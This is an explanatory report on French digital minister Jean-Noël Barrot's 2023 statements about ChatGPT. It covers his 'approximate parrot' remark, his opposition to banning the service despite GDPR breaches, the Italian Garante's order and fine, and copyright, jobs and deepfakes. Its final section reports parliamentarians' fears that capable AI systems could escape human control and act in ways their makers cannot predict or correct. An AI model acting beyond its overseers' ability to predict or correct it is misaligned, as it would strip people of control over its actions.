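# Jean-Noël Barrot's 2023 statements on ChatGPT and generative AI

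## Who was Jean-Noël Barrot in 2023, and what did he first say about ChatGPT?

Jean-Noël Barrot is a French politician of the centrist Democratic Movement (MoDem). He was minister delegate for digital transition and telecommunications from July 2022 to January 2024, so he was responsible for stating the French government's position on ChatGPT when the chatbot became a political subject in early 2023. He called it an "approximate parrot", a phrase that members of parliament quoted back to him throughout the spring. Some weeks after that remark, he said that the service did not respect European privacy law but that France should not ban it.

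Barrot has been minister for Europe and foreign affairs since September 2024. Public Sénat's *Jean-Noël Barrot, invité du Grand Jury* used that title for him in November 2026.

### Office and career

Barrot came to the digital portfolio as an economist. According to Wikipedia's article *Jean-Noël Barrot*, he earned master's degrees from the business school HEC Paris, Sciences Po and the Paris School of Economics, and a doctorate from HEC in 2013. He then became a research affiliate at MIT's Sloan School of Management and, in 2017, an assistant professor at HEC. That year he also won a seat in the National Assembly, where he worked mostly on public finance, serving as a vice president of the finance committee and co-writing a proposal against a form of tax avoidance on dividends. When he joined Élisabeth Borne's government, a Le Monde headline described him as little known for any work in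 the digital sector.

Barrot was a minister delegate, or junior minister, under Bruno Le Maire, the minister of the economy, finance and industrial and digital sovereignty. Les Echos (2022) reported that he inherited the last stretch of France's fibre-optic rollout and responsibility for applying two new EU laws, the Digital Markets Act on the market power of large platforms and the Digital Services Act on their duties towards illegal content. He also had money and training to work with for artificial intelligence. In an early committee hearing, whose minutes the Assemblée nationale published, he pointed to the state investment plan France 2030 and its "acceleration strategies" for five technologies, including AI.

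None of this gave him direct power over ChatGPT. The French data protection regulator does not take orders from ministers, and the EU's institutions were still negotiating the law on AI. He shared authority over digital education with the ministers of education and of higher education, as he reminded deputies in May 2023. He also had to keep away from any file involving Uber, because his sister was its communications director in Europe.

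### ChatGPT and the rules around it

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a generative AI system, a type of program trained on large amounts of existing material to produce text, images or other content. It answers users' requests word by word, using statistical patterns learned from its training text. In April 2023, the senator André Gattolin told his colleagues that ChatGPT had reached 100 million downloads in two months, compared with nine months for TikTok.

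The French argument over ChatGPT centred on two EU laws, one in force and one in draft, and two data protection regulators. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 and governs what organisations may do with personal data. The CNIL, an independent authority, enforces it in France. Its Italian counterpart, the Garante, restricted ChatGPT on 30 March 2023. The European Commission proposed the second law, the AI Act, in April 2021, and it remained under negotiation throughout 2023. Barrot told deputies that the act would regulate uses of AI, forbidding some, such as mass surveillance, placing conditions on others, such as software in medicine or transport, and leaving video games more or less alone.

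The order of his statements matters because a stronger version of ChatGPT and the Italian decision came after his first remark but before his better-known ones.

- Early January: Barrot met Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and told him that the people whose work trains such systems ought to receive payment. He gave this account himself four months later, in the Assemblée nationale's *Audition de M. Jean-Noël Barrot* (2023).
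- 20 February: he called ChatGPT an approximate parrot on the radio station France Info.
- Early April: he answered a deputy's question about national AI strategy, which turned out to be the work of ChatGPT. The Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* has the exchange, published on 5 April.
- 7 April: Politico reported his view that ChatGPT broke privacy law but that a ban was wrong. Techzine's *French Digital Minister* relays the report, with his complaint about a wave of "technophilia" and then one of "technophobia".
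- 12 April: he replied for the government in a Senate debate on generative AI, which the Sénat (2023) published in its official summary record.
- 17 April: he spoke at a Club Les Echos event, the subject of Wavestone's *Quelle politique nationale en matière de souveraineté numérique* (2023).
- 9 May: he appeared before the National Assembly's committee on culture and education, a day before he took a bill on online safety to the cabinet.
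- June: he answered a deputy, Jean-François Portarrieu, who wanted to know what had come of a 2018 report on AI by the mathematician and former deputy Cédric Villani. The Assemblée nationale published that exchange too.
- 15 June: he explained to La Tribune how he saw the GDPR's effect on AI development, in an interview by Rolland (2023), in *La tech est la meilleure chance de la France*.
- Mid-2023: he called the European Parliament's position on the AI Act "excessive", according to AI Business' *France*.

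### The approximate parrot

In a radio interview on the morning of Monday 20 February 2023, Barrot granted that ChatGPT was a fascinating tool, but said that "in this state" it was no more than an approximate parrot (*perroquet approximatif*) that summed up the astronomical quantities of information on the internet. The Spanish news agency EFE reported on the interview at length.

Debate about ChatGPT at the time centred on cheating. In late January, Sciences Po, where Barrot had earned one of his degrees, barred its students from using the chatbot, under threat of sanctions, according to Franceinfo's *ChatGPT devient un allié, ces enseignants apprivoisent l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). Senator Jean-Claude Requier later said the ban covered only use without a teacher's supervision. Barrot urged schools and universities to bring such tools into their teaching gradually and to see ChatGPT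 as a help with complex tasks rather than a threat.

Barrot's put-down of ChatGPT is consistent with his advice. If the tool is often slightly wrong, pupils need to learn where it goes wrong, and they won't learn that from a ban. Some teachers had reached the same conclusion on their own. The ten or so Franceinfo interviewed all refused to ignore ChatGPT, and one, David Plumel, thought it better to explain its faults and limits to pupils. Barrot could only recommend this approach, because the decision lay with the universities and his two colleagues in government.

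He was far less dismissive of AI in general. He said it "saves lives" and had helped to find the Covid-19 vaccine and detect cancers sooner. The dangers he listed included discrimination, manipulation and dehumanisation by systems that have no capacity for judgement. He said France was working on the European regulation, which would make the creators of AI systems responsible for them and require them to report discriminatory incidents to the authorities. He wanted people to master these technologies rather than endure them, a phrase he later repeated in parliament. He also announced that the government planned to train 400,000 digital specialists by 2030.

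Then he talked about text-message scams. The government was preparing a filter to warn people who were about to open a known fraudulent site, with a first trial planned for September, during the Rugby World Cup. *Le gouvernement veut s’attaquer à l’« insécurité numérique »* (Marchand, 2023) treated the filter as the main news of the interview. The parrot remark was a passing line in a conversation that covered much else, and it was not obvious that day that it was the part people would remember.

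### How the phrase came back

In early April, the Socialist deputy Hervé Saulignac asked Barrot a question in the National Assembly that ChatGPT had written in full. It asked whether the government had a strategy for AI, and cited a Stanford team that had trained a rival to ChatGPT's model for 600 dollars and publications that suggested a "strong" AI was near. Barrot replied with the 1.5 billion euros of the national strategy, its four research institutes and its 190 university chairs. Saulignac then told him that he had just answered "the 578th deputy", meaning ChatGPT, since the Assembly has 577 deputies.

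Barrot told Saulignac not to lose hope in human intelligence, since he had seen the rest of the question coming, and began to explain the AI Act. Another Socialist, Valérie Rabault, called out that he should not give a robot's answer to a robot's question. Saulignac had partly supported Barrot's point, though, by noting that the program had left out security, freedom and democracy, the issues he cared about. ChatGPT could write a plausible question for a deputy, but only a generic one.

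A week later, the phrase "approximate parrot" came up in the Senate. Christian Redon-Sarrazy, who sat with the Socialist group, opened his speech with the promise and threats of generative AI, including more efficient work, upheaval in employment, and false content that is increasingly hard to tell from true. He then disclosed that ChatGPT had generated 95% of this opening, and he credited it with his conclusion as well. He told Barrot that the "approximate parrot" had set out the benefits, risks and limits in a minute. Yet later in the speech he described such systems as often mere factories of illusion that rest on statistical correlations, which is close to what Barrot had said on the radio.

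Stéphane Ravier said more bluntly that Barrot had not grasped the scale of a revolution that would soon make Google obsolete. Pierre-Antoine Levi, a centrist, approved of Barrot's refusal to ban ChatGPT but thought he must have tried version 3, because Levi found version 4 impressively sensible and precise.

Barrot stood by his view. He held up a sheet of notes to show that he had written his own speech, and said that generative AI was no new Pythia, the oracle of ancient Delphi. He said it rearranged existing content without knowing the world and, disagreeing with Ravier, called it "a stochastic parrot, that is to say approximate". He also cited Blaise Pascal, who built a calculating machine in the seventeenth century and who, according to Barrot, held that the will distinguishes man from machine. Barrot did not directly answer Redon-Sarrazy's question. He cited him only for the view that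 technology is neither poison nor remedy, although the senator had called it both. The Sénat's record, which condenses the speeches, also shows no answer to Levi's point about the versions.

### Was it a fair description?

Critics of language models had used the phrase "stochastic parrot" since 2021 for programs that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning. Barrot's explanation of *stochastic* as *approximate* is wrong, or at least loose. *Stochastic* means that chance plays a part, since the program gives each possible next word a probability and draws one. *Approximate* describes how close the result comes to the truth. A system can be one without the other. For example, a roll of a die is stochastic, while an old map is approximate.

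The adjective describes the ChatGPT of February 2023 well. The physicist Patrick Flandrin, a former president of the French Academy of Sciences, explained in L'Humanité Magazine (2023) that its makers had not designed it to give answers that are necessarily correct. It could not yet look up facts, according to Nota's *Le robot qui valait un milliard de singes* (2023), a magazine portrait of the system that draws on François Fleuret, a professor of machine learning in Geneva. Two senators in the April debate had tried it on their own speeches. Gattolin found the result pleasant but flat, and Monique de Marco found it disappointing.

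The noun "parrot" is less apt, because a parrot repeats what it has heard. Fleuret also compared ChatGPT to a highly gifted imitator, and to a child who had learned nothing at school except how to express itself, but he added that it had "emergent properties", abilities that went far beyond anything its makers had taught it. Senator Jean-Jacques Panunzi mentioned that ChatGPT had passed the American bar exam, which is hard to do by repetition.

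Barrot also dropped his own hedge. In February he had said "in this state", which limited his remark to the version then available and left room for the next one. By 12 April the next version was out, and Levi had just praised it in front of Barrot, who now described what generative AI is and is not without mentioning its state. His February remark was a fair, if partial, comment on one product at the time, but in April he was defining a whole technology, and his definition does not fit the far more capable systems of late 2026.

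On 9 May, Barrot gave his parrot comparison another meaning. Emmanuelle Anthoine, a deputy from the conservative Républicains, quoted the phrase to him and asked about authors' rights, since generative AI systems make new works out of other people's. Barrot replied that copyright was exactly what he had in mind when he chose the word "parrot", even if he had called the parrot approximate.

Barrot may have had copyright in mind when he called ChatGPT a parrot. The January meeting with Altman, if his account of it is right, shows that he was thinking about payment for creators before he used the phrase. But EFE's report of the February interview doesn't mention copyright, and in the Senate he had defended the phrase by saying that the machine does not know the world. The copyright reading appeared only when a deputy suggested it, and his "even if" shows the problem with that reading, since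 an author has most to fear from a parrot that repeats the work exactly.

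## Why did he oppose a ban on a service that he thought broke privacy law?

Barrot thought that OpenAI could easily fix some of ChatGPT's breaches of the GDPR, and that the rest came from a problem that European developers would face too. In his view, a reading of the law strict enough to forbid ChatGPT would also stop Europe from building anything like it. He gave this argument in full only on 9 May, after the service had returned to Italy. In early April, a week after Italy restricted ChatGPT, he had argued in much more general terms.

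### The Italian order

On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened an urgent investigation on its own initiative, and on 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, give four grounds for the order:

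- OpenAI did not inform users, or other people whose data it had collected, about what it did with the data.
- It had no proper legal basis for collecting personal data to train its algorithms.
- What ChatGPT said about people did not always match the facts.
- Nothing checked users' ages, although OpenAI's own terms required them to be at least 13.

Legally, this was a temporary limitation while the Garante investigated. Most people called it a ban, and for Italians it worked like one, since ChatGPT can't answer people without processing what they type. OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it would comply, and blocked access from Italy in the meantime.

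The Garante published its terms for lifting the restriction on 12 April. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), OpenAI had to explain its data processing on its website, let people correct or delete false statements about themselves, and let those who had never used ChatGPT object to the use of their data. The GDPR allows an organisation to process personal data only on one of six legal grounds. For training on users' data, the Garante told OpenAI to stop citing its contract with users and to rely on either their consent or its own "legitimate interest", which requires a company to weigh its purpose against the rights of the people concerned.

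ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline. Vallet (2023), a CNIL official who reviewed the Italian case in a presentation that June, counted nine measures that OpenAI had taken. One was a page explaining to users and non-users which personal data trained the system, according to *At the speed of AI* (2023), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that some of the new information also went to users outside Europe. OpenAI still had to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May and, by 30 September, have an age verification system that did more than ask users their age.

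### The remarks of 6 April

Barrot spoke before the Garante had published any of these terms. On 6 April he appeared at Tech for Future, an event that the newspaper La Tribune held at the Grand Rex in Paris. When asked whether France should follow Italy, he said "non". Techzine quoted his objections to a ban but only paraphrased his view that ChatGPT broke privacy law. The parliamentary minutes are stronger evidence of this view. On 9 May he told deputies that OpenAI had kept users' data in conditions that did not comply with the GDPR's principles.

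On 6 April, Barrot gave general reasons for his opposition. He said that technology was neither good nor bad in itself, and described both a ban and a moratorium as symptoms of "technophobia". In late March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter that called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Barrot still opposed the idea around the time of the G7 digital ministers' meeting at the end of April, when he told Reuters that a pause was not the right response, a remark that PaymentsJournal also reported.

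But a moratorium and the Italian order have little in common. The moratorium proposed in the letter would have applied to every laboratory because of what future systems might do. The Garante's order, made under a law that had applied for five years, concerned what one company had already done with people's data. Someone can think the moratorium foolish and the order proper, and Barrot's remarks about technophobia give no reason to reject both.

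He also described a French strategy to master the technology first and then "frame" the innovation so that it complied with society's principles. He had told Saulignac much the same in the National Assembly a few days earlier. Blocman (2023), in *ChatGPT scrutinised by data protection agencies*, similarly quotes him as preferring to regulate innovation rather than block ChatGPT.

This order of steps makes sense for the AI Act, which was still a draft, but is harder to apply to the GDPR, which was already in force. Barrot probably didn't mean that a company could go on breaking the law until France had caught up with it technically, though his strategy, taken literally, would allow that. The GDPR gives regulators a range of measures, from warnings and reprimands to orders to comply by a certain date, fines and limits on processing. A minister can therefore consistently say that a service is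 unlawful and that stopping it is the wrong remedy. Barrot did not say on 6 April which remedy he would have preferred.

His position was common among European governments. The German digital ministry also rejected a ban, and Sweden had no plans to block the service, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT ban*. The French and Irish data protection authorities had contacted the Garante about its findings.

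### The answer to Frédérique Meunier

On 9 May, Frédérique Meunier, a deputy from the Républicains, reminded Barrot in committee that he had called the Italian decision a "bad answer". She asked what legal framework he wanted and how to regulate AI without slowing it down. Barrot replied that the Italian decision raised one of the most worrying issues with generative AI.

According to the Assemblée nationale's minutes, Barrot saw two problems. The first was that OpenAI had mishandled the data of ChatGPT's users. He said this was easy to correct, and that the company had partly done so thanks to the Garante's intervention. The second, still unsolved, was that training requires very large samples of data. If Europeans wanted to develop such tools rather than borrow them from other powers, they had to reconcile the use of these samples with the GDPR and their own idea of privacy.

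He then rejected a "rigoriste" (over-strict) reading of the GDPR that would forbid the development of AI in Europe, which he said the Garante had seemed to want. He called this approach "insensée" (senseless). He wanted to balance innovation and regulation, partly through technical means and partly by changing the regulatory framework, and he pointed out that the GDPR was much older than generative AI.

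The second problem was real because a model's training text contains the names, opinions and life stories of millions of people who have no contract with the developer. The developer can't ask them all for consent, so in practice the only legal basis left is legitimate interest, and in 2023 nobody knew how regulators would weigh that interest against people's rights. If they found no legal basis, a French start-up would be in the same position as OpenAI, but without a large American market to fall back on.

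Barrot was right that fixing the service had not resolved the problem with its training. In its terms of 12 April, the Garante gave OpenAI a choice of legal bases for training on users' data and gave non-users the right to object, but it did not say whether OpenAI had been entitled to collect non-users' data from the internet.

He was less fair to the Garante. By 9 May, ChatGPT had been running again in Italy for eleven days, and the Garante had spent four weeks asking OpenAI to choose a lawful ground for training, which an authority that wanted to forbid AI development would not do. He softened the accusation with "seemed", but that impression fits the order of 30 March better than the Garante's later actions.

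He also did not mention the missing age checks or the false statements about people, which were two of the Garante's four grounds. The first omission is odd because he had just spoken to the same committee in favour of age verification on social networks. The second is odd because he had called ChatGPT approximate, and an approximate answer about a real person can breach the GDPR's accuracy principle.

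### Did the restriction work?

The best argument for the Garante is that its intervention led OpenAI to correct some of the problems, as Barrot had conceded. The corrections took four weeks. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which is otherwise sceptical of what European regulators achieved, credits the restriction with adding a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check to a product with a vast number of users. It argues that OpenAI and other large AI companies would not have made such changes voluntarily.

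That is difficult to prove, because several authorities were putting pressure on OpenAI at the same time. In the first week of April, the company promised the Garante more transparency and better ways to correct or delete data. But it made this promise after the order, and the Garante had written the terms that OpenAI met by 28 April. OpenAI complied less with demands that did not have this pressure behind them. The Garante later found that the company had never run the information campaign due in May, after the authority had restored Italians' access.

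If so, Barrot's contrast between banning a technology and regulating it doesn't fit the Italian case well, because the Garante used a temporary ban to make OpenAI accept conditions. He could have argued that a deadline and the threat of a fine would have achieved the same result without cutting Italians off for a month, and he may have been right. On 9 May he welcomed the corrections but didn't say how he would have obtained them.

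### From revising the GDPR to explaining it

Barrot's view of the GDPR changed between April and June. At Tech for Future, where he said ChatGPT broke the GDPR, he also said that some of the law's provisions would need to be revisited so that generative AI could develop fully in Europe, according to Rolland, who reminded him of this in a June interview for La Tribune. At the Club Les Echos on 17 April, he said that the AI Act answered only some of the questions about AI and that other laws would have to follow, according to Wavestone. On 9 May he spoke of letting the "regulatory framework" evolve. That could include the AI Act, but he went straight on to discuss the GDPR's age, so he evidently had that law in mind too.

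In mid-June, Rolland told Barrot that the big American technology companies and advertising associations were now calling for the European Commission to weaken the GDPR when it reviewed the law. Barrot replied that weakening it had not been his intention at all. He said European companies might see the law as a brake because they feared they could not use the data they needed. But he now described the GDPR as a living and complex text, open to interpretation, and asked Europe's data protection authorities to explain as quickly as possible what developers had to do. He wanted French and European companies to be able to build language models legally and in the spirit of the GDPR.

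He consistently wanted Europeans to be able to train large models without breaking the law. But he retreated from revisiting the law's provisions, which is work for the EU's legislators, to interpreting them, which is work for regulators. Explaining a rule helps a company that finds it too strict much less than amending it would.

Barrot presented the June answer as a clarification, which it was in a narrow sense, because someone can want to revise a law without wanting to weaken it. But he did not dispute Rolland's account of his April remarks, and he did not repeat the request. The new position was also easier to defend, because it separated him from the advertising lobby and because guidance could arrive in months, while an amendment to the GDPR would take years.

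### The CNIL's part

CPO Magazine's *ChatGPT Racking Up Privacy Complaints in EU, Regulators Asked to Investigate* pointed out that any French ban was for the CNIL to decide. Barrot's "non" was therefore only a political opinion, as was his view that ChatGPT broke the law, which he gave before the CNIL had announced an investigation.

On 5 April the CNIL confirmed that it had received two complaints about ChatGPT, according to The Jakarta Post's *ChatGPT faces growing scrutiny in Europe* (2023). On 13 April it announced that it was examining five. One came from Éric Bothorel, a deputy from President Macron's party. A member of Barrot's own majority was therefore asking the regulator to look into ChatGPT a week after Barrot had spoken against banning it. Also on 13 April, the Spanish data protection authority opened an investigation on its own initiative. The European Data Protection Board,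 which brings together the national authorities, set up a task force for them to share information about ChatGPT and possible enforcement.

On 16 May, a week after Barrot's committee hearing, the CNIL published an action plan for AI. It would handle the complaints against OpenAI and audit AI systems, but also study how data is collected from the public web and guide developers on how to train models lawfully. By the time Barrot asked for quick guidance in June, the French regulator had already promised some.

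The first draft guidance sheets followed in October 2023. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board issued an opinion on personal data in AI models, the first Europe-wide guidance on the subject. In June 2025 the CNIL published its recommendations on legitimate interest, which accept it as a possible ground for training AI, including on data collected from the web, if the developer takes enough precautions. Barrot had wanted the answers "as quickly as possible", but the main ones took between eighteen months and two years.

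### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In December 2024 it announced a 15 million euro fine, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations in collecting users personal* reported. The Garante found that OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data, had informed people poorly, had not verified ages and had failed to notify it of the March 2023 data breach. It also ordered a new six-month information campaign to replace the one that had not happened.

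OpenAI challenged the decision, and on 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with its main European establishment in one country answers mainly to that country's authority for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had no such establishment when ChatGPT came out, so any national authority could act. The Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's main European establishment on 15 February 2024, nine months before the Garante made its final decision.

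The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board that the French and Swedish authorities had requested. It held that a case moves to the new lead authority if there is no final decision yet. It did not examine OpenAI's nine other objections, including those about training, or rule on the emergency order of March 2023. In the week of the judgment, the Garante was still waiting for the court's reasons before considering an appeal.

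No court has ruled on whether Barrot was right that ChatGPT broke the GDPR. The Garante found that it did, and a Cross-Border Data Forum article described those findings as hard to contest, but the decision that contained them is void. As of March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on the launch period, so the five French complaints had not led to one either. The Rome court noted that other authorities, which it did not name, had passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland.

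This record gives some support to both sides of the 2023 argument. Italy's emergency measure led to changes in ChatGPT within a month, but its later formal sanction failed. As Barrot wanted, France never restricted ChatGPT, but the CNIL, to which he left the complaints, issued no public ruling on his claim that OpenAI had broken privacy law.

### The law he wanted to revisit

Barrot's April idea came back in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the changes would make clear that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI, reducing legal uncertainty about publicly available data. Two months earlier, former European Central Bank president Mario Draghi had argued that the GDPR made data about 20% more expensive for European companies than for American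 ones. His argument is close to Barrot's June 2023 description of a "brake", although Barrot was describing how companies perceived the law and gave no figure.

The proposal suggests that he gave up on revision too early, or at least that guidance had not removed the uncertainty he complained about. PPC Land also mentions a March 2026 analysis of 19 regulatory guidelines and actions, which found that regulators still disagreed deeply about the legal bases for training generative models.

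Yet legitimate interest, the legal ground that the Commission wants to secure, was already available in 2023. On 12 April, the Garante offered it to OpenAI as one of two grounds for processing users' data. Four weeks later, Barrot accused the Italians of seeming to want to forbid AI.

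## Which risks did he name, and what did he propose against them?

Besides privacy, Barrot named several other risks of AI: disinformation, the unpaid use of creative work, upheaval in jobs, carbon emissions, badly paid data work and cybercrime. He had specific proposals against disinformation and a preliminary one on copyright. On the other risks, he mostly conceded the problem and pointed to a law or a budget that dealt with part of it. Several members of parliament also asked him about losing control of AI, but he gave no view on it in those exchanges.

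Most of his statements on these risks come from the Senate debate of 12 April and the committee hearing of 9 May, and he had little time in either. In the Senate he answered twelve speakers in one speech, and two senators signalled that his time was up before he finished.

### False images and false text

By April 2023, fake photographs of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket and Donald Trump in handcuffs had spread widely, and Panunzi mentioned both in the Senate. According to the verbatim record (Sénat, 2023), Barrot replied that the AI Act's transparency requirements would always let citizens tell a human from a machine.

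He went further on 9 May, when the deputy Béatrice Descamps asked about fake photos, videos and articles. He called disinformation a major problem. He said the AI Act had almost anticipated deepfakes (realistic AI-made images or recordings of people), because it would require images made with the help of AI to carry a notice saying so. But he added that fakes had become so easy to produce that France might have to revise its own law on such montages and its penalties.

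A labelling requirement works mainly on people willing to obey it. Someone who wants a fake photograph to pass as real will leave the label off, and Gattolin had just told the Senate that no tool could yet detect AI-generated work the way plagiarism software detects copying. So Barrot promised the Senate more than labels could achieve, and his tentative remark about penalties was more useful.

The bill Barrot took to the cabinet on 10 May 2023 became the law of 21 May 2024 on securing and regulating the digital space, four months after he left the digital portfolio. The penal code already made it an offence to publish a montage of someone's image or words without their consent. The new law extended this offence to AI-generated content, unless the content is obviously artificial or labelled as such, and created a separate offence for sexual deepfakes. Both offences protect the person depicted,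 so they don't cover an invented news article or a fake photograph of an explosion with nobody recognisable in it.

Barrot relied on platform regulation and media education to counter disinformation in general. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks to public debate and give researchers access to data, with fines of up to 6% of turnover. The government also had a media education programme for pupils, and partnerships with Le Monde and France Télévisions for teaching materials. These measures were not designed for generative AI, but they would apply to a false story whether a person or a program had written it.

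He spoke about crime more briefly. *Revivez #LaREF23* (MEDEF, 2023) quotes him at a conference held by MEDEF, the employers' federation, where he called AI "dual", useful for both the common good and malicious ends, and said that cybercriminals were already wondering how to use it. The anti-scam filter in his bill could help a little, since it doesn't depend on how convincing the message is.

### Paying the people whose work trains the models

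When Céline Calvez, from the president's party, asked how to protect works that AI uses without naming their authors, Barrot told deputies about his January meeting with Sam Altman. He said he had told Altman that paying creators was a matter of justice but also of efficiency, because creators who receive nothing will refuse to let their work be used for training. According to Barrot, Altman agreed.

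The efficiency argument appeals to OpenAI's own interests, so it is a sensible one to put to its chief executive. But it only works if creators can withhold their work, and developers had already collected a great deal of it from the internet. It is stronger for new work and for archives that are not freely available online. Senator Sylvie Robert had told Barrot in April that a simple right to opt out of training would not be enough, and that leaving things as they were would mean giving up on effective copyright. The argument from justice doesn't depend on creators' bargaining power, though a company has less reason to act on it.

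Barrot's model was the European rules on "neighbouring rights" for the press, which oblige platforms such as Google and Facebook to pay publishers for using their articles. France became the first EU country to adopt these rules in 2019, and Google signed an agreement with an alliance of French newspapers in 2021. Barrot told the committee that, with chatbots, this work would have to be done again, or the media would again lose part of the value they create.

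Anthoine then asked whether AI applications trained on protected works should also owe neighbouring rights. Barrot replied that France had solved the problem for social networks and now had to do so for AI, although the two situations were not identical. He neither accepted nor rejected her proposal. It is hard to apply because a chatbot's answer usually draws on so many texts that it is unclear whom to pay, or how much, whereas a news aggregator shows a recognisable extract from a particular article.

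Calvez asked whether the rights to a work made with AI belonged to the software's designers or its users, and Barrot said he did not know. He thought the two groups might share them, and that the question was too recent for a definitive answer.

Barrot also said that if the European negotiations on the AI Act failed, France could possibly bring some of its provisions into national law early. The negotiations produced a compromise, which the Council adopted in February 2024. The government supported it, the economy ministry wrote in reply to *Les dangers de l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question from the deputy Ménard.

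More than two years after Barrot's meeting with Altman, the government was still working out how to organise payment. On 2 June 2025, Clara Chappaz, then minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, opened talks between AI developers and rights holders with a speech, *Lancement concertation IA et culture* (2025). The talks were due to run until November and to study whether various forms of payment were feasible, according to the Ministère de la Culture's *Lancement de la concertation entre les développeurs de modèles d'IA générative*. A few companies had already signed agreements when the talks opened.

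The day after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, Barrot wrote on X that Altman, his team and their talents were welcome in France, according to Reuters' *Ousted OpenAI CEO Altman welcome in France, minister says* (2023).

### Jobs

In his fullest statement on employment, only a few sentences long, Barrot told senators that generative AI would probably relieve workers of hard, repetitive and tedious tasks, but would shake up whole professions. He said the government therefore had to give people the means to use these tools and ensure they were adopted with "social justice".

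Barrot did not say what social justice would require, although senators had asked for specifics. Requier asked how to share productivity gains and suggested a four-day week as one possibility. Cyril Pellevat asked how the government would retrain people whose jobs became obsolete. Barrot talked about the national AI strategy, which had doubled the number of AI graduates and added 500 doctoral students. These graduates and students will build AI systems, but Pellevat had also asked about workers those systems might replace.

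Jobs came up again on 9 May, when Meunier cited a Goldman Sachs study suggesting that AI could affect 300 million full-time jobs. Jean-Claude Raux, a Green deputy, cited the study's estimate that 18% of jobs could eventually be at risk. Barrot answered both deputies on other points but did not mention employment. He had many questions to answer, on topics from pornography to digital radio, so his silence is weak evidence of his views on jobs.

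The economy ministry gave a fuller answer on 6 June, when it replied to *Intelligences artificielles génératives*, a written question from Parmentier to Le Maire. The government had set aside nearly 700 million euros for AI education and training. It had so far chosen seven projects, backed by 54.4 million euros of public money, to train more than 50,000 people by 2030. LaborIA, a research programme the labour ministry had set up in 2021 with the computer science institute Inria, was studying how AI changed work inside companies.

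In its later reply to Ménard, the ministry said LaborIA's work tended to show that adopting AI usually moved staff from one task to another. This is only mildly reassuring, because the programme published its first results in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, and they can't have captured much of the effect that worried senators.

### Carbon emissions and data work

Left-wing members of parliament asked Barrot about harms that ChatGPT's users don't see. In the Senate, the Communist Pascal Savoldelli said that OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than two dollars an hour to label toxic content so it could clean ChatGPT's training data. Monique de Marco put their pay at one to two dollars a day, so one of the two senators must have mistaken the unit. She also complained that the title of the debate, on the economic, social and political effects of generative AI, left out the climate.

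Barrot conceded that the carbon footprint was among the subjects the AI Act did not cover, and that the government would have to be vigilant about the exploitation of workers in the global South.

In May, Raux pressed Barrot further, saying that AI had not yet abolished a single job but was breaking up hundreds of millions of them in countries such as Madagascar, Venezuela and Colombia. He cited the sociologist Antonio Casilli's finding that median pay for this work was around two dollars an hour, without health insurance or a pension. Raux had found no answers in an interview on AI safeguards that Barrot had given to Libération the week before. He asked when the government would make technology companies take responsibility for the damage they risked causing to work and the environment, and how to stop promises of automation from hiding plans to subcontract small tasks abroad.

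The minister admitted that neither subject was yet fully taken into account. He expected the "duty of vigilance", whose principle the EU had adopted, to deal with them gradually. This duty requires large companies to identify and try to prevent harm to people and the environment in their own operations and among their suppliers. It is a reasonable tool because the workers Raux described often have no employment contract, let alone one with the company that trains the model. But Barrot did not say which AI companies it would cover or what it would require them to pay.

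Barrot said that digital technology accounted for 2.5% of France's carbon footprint, and that 80% of this came from devices and their manufacture. He said people would only need to keep their phones, tablets, computers and televisions for two more years to hold emissions at 17 million tonnes in 2030.

This doesn't answer Raux's question, which was about the growing energy use of the data centres where companies train and run AI models. Keeping an old television doesn't reduce that use. Barrot's figures cover the whole digital sector, of which generative AI was still a small part, so they can't show how much it would add.

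### Loss of control

Saulignac said ChatGPT had left several things out of its question, including threats to freedom, democracy and civilisation. He said that AI research was controlled by private groups with no interest in slowing down, and that the European legislative process was too long. He wanted France to urge the major democracies to create a regulatory authority very quickly.

In the exchange the Assemblée nationale published on 5 April, Barrot replied that Europe would soon be the first democracy in the world to have a framework for AI. He meant the AI Act, which has tiers for banned, conditional and free uses.

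This answers part of Saulignac's complaint, since a ban on mass surveillance protects liberty. It addresses the fear of losing control less well, because the tiers Barrot described sort AI by use. Someone who fears that a very capable system will act in ways its makers can't predict or stop is worried about the system itself, even in a permitted use.

The same fear came up in the Senate a week later. Requier warned against waiting until some of the issues raised by AI were out of control, and Redon-Sarrazy said one of the main fears was that humans would be overtaken by their own creation. Levi said OpenAI had announced a version 5 for December with abilities equivalent to human intelligence.

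Barrot came closest to a reply when he said that the government intended to dictate the course of things to technology rather than the reverse, but he did not say how. He may also have meant his point from Pascal about the will as reassurance, reasoning that a machine without a will can't want to escape. But a system without a will can still be out of control if nobody can reliably predict or correct what it does.

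In June, Portarrieu told Barrot that generative AI carried considerable risks "if we lose control". Barrot answered, according to the Assemblée nationale, that France had to develop its own models and must not depend on powerful private interests. His answer addressed who would own AI rather than whether people could control it. These are separate problems, since a French model could be as hard to control as an American one.

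He may have said more elsewhere. According to an Assemblée nationale document on international AI governance, he and Le Maire represented France at the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held on 1 and 2 November 2023.

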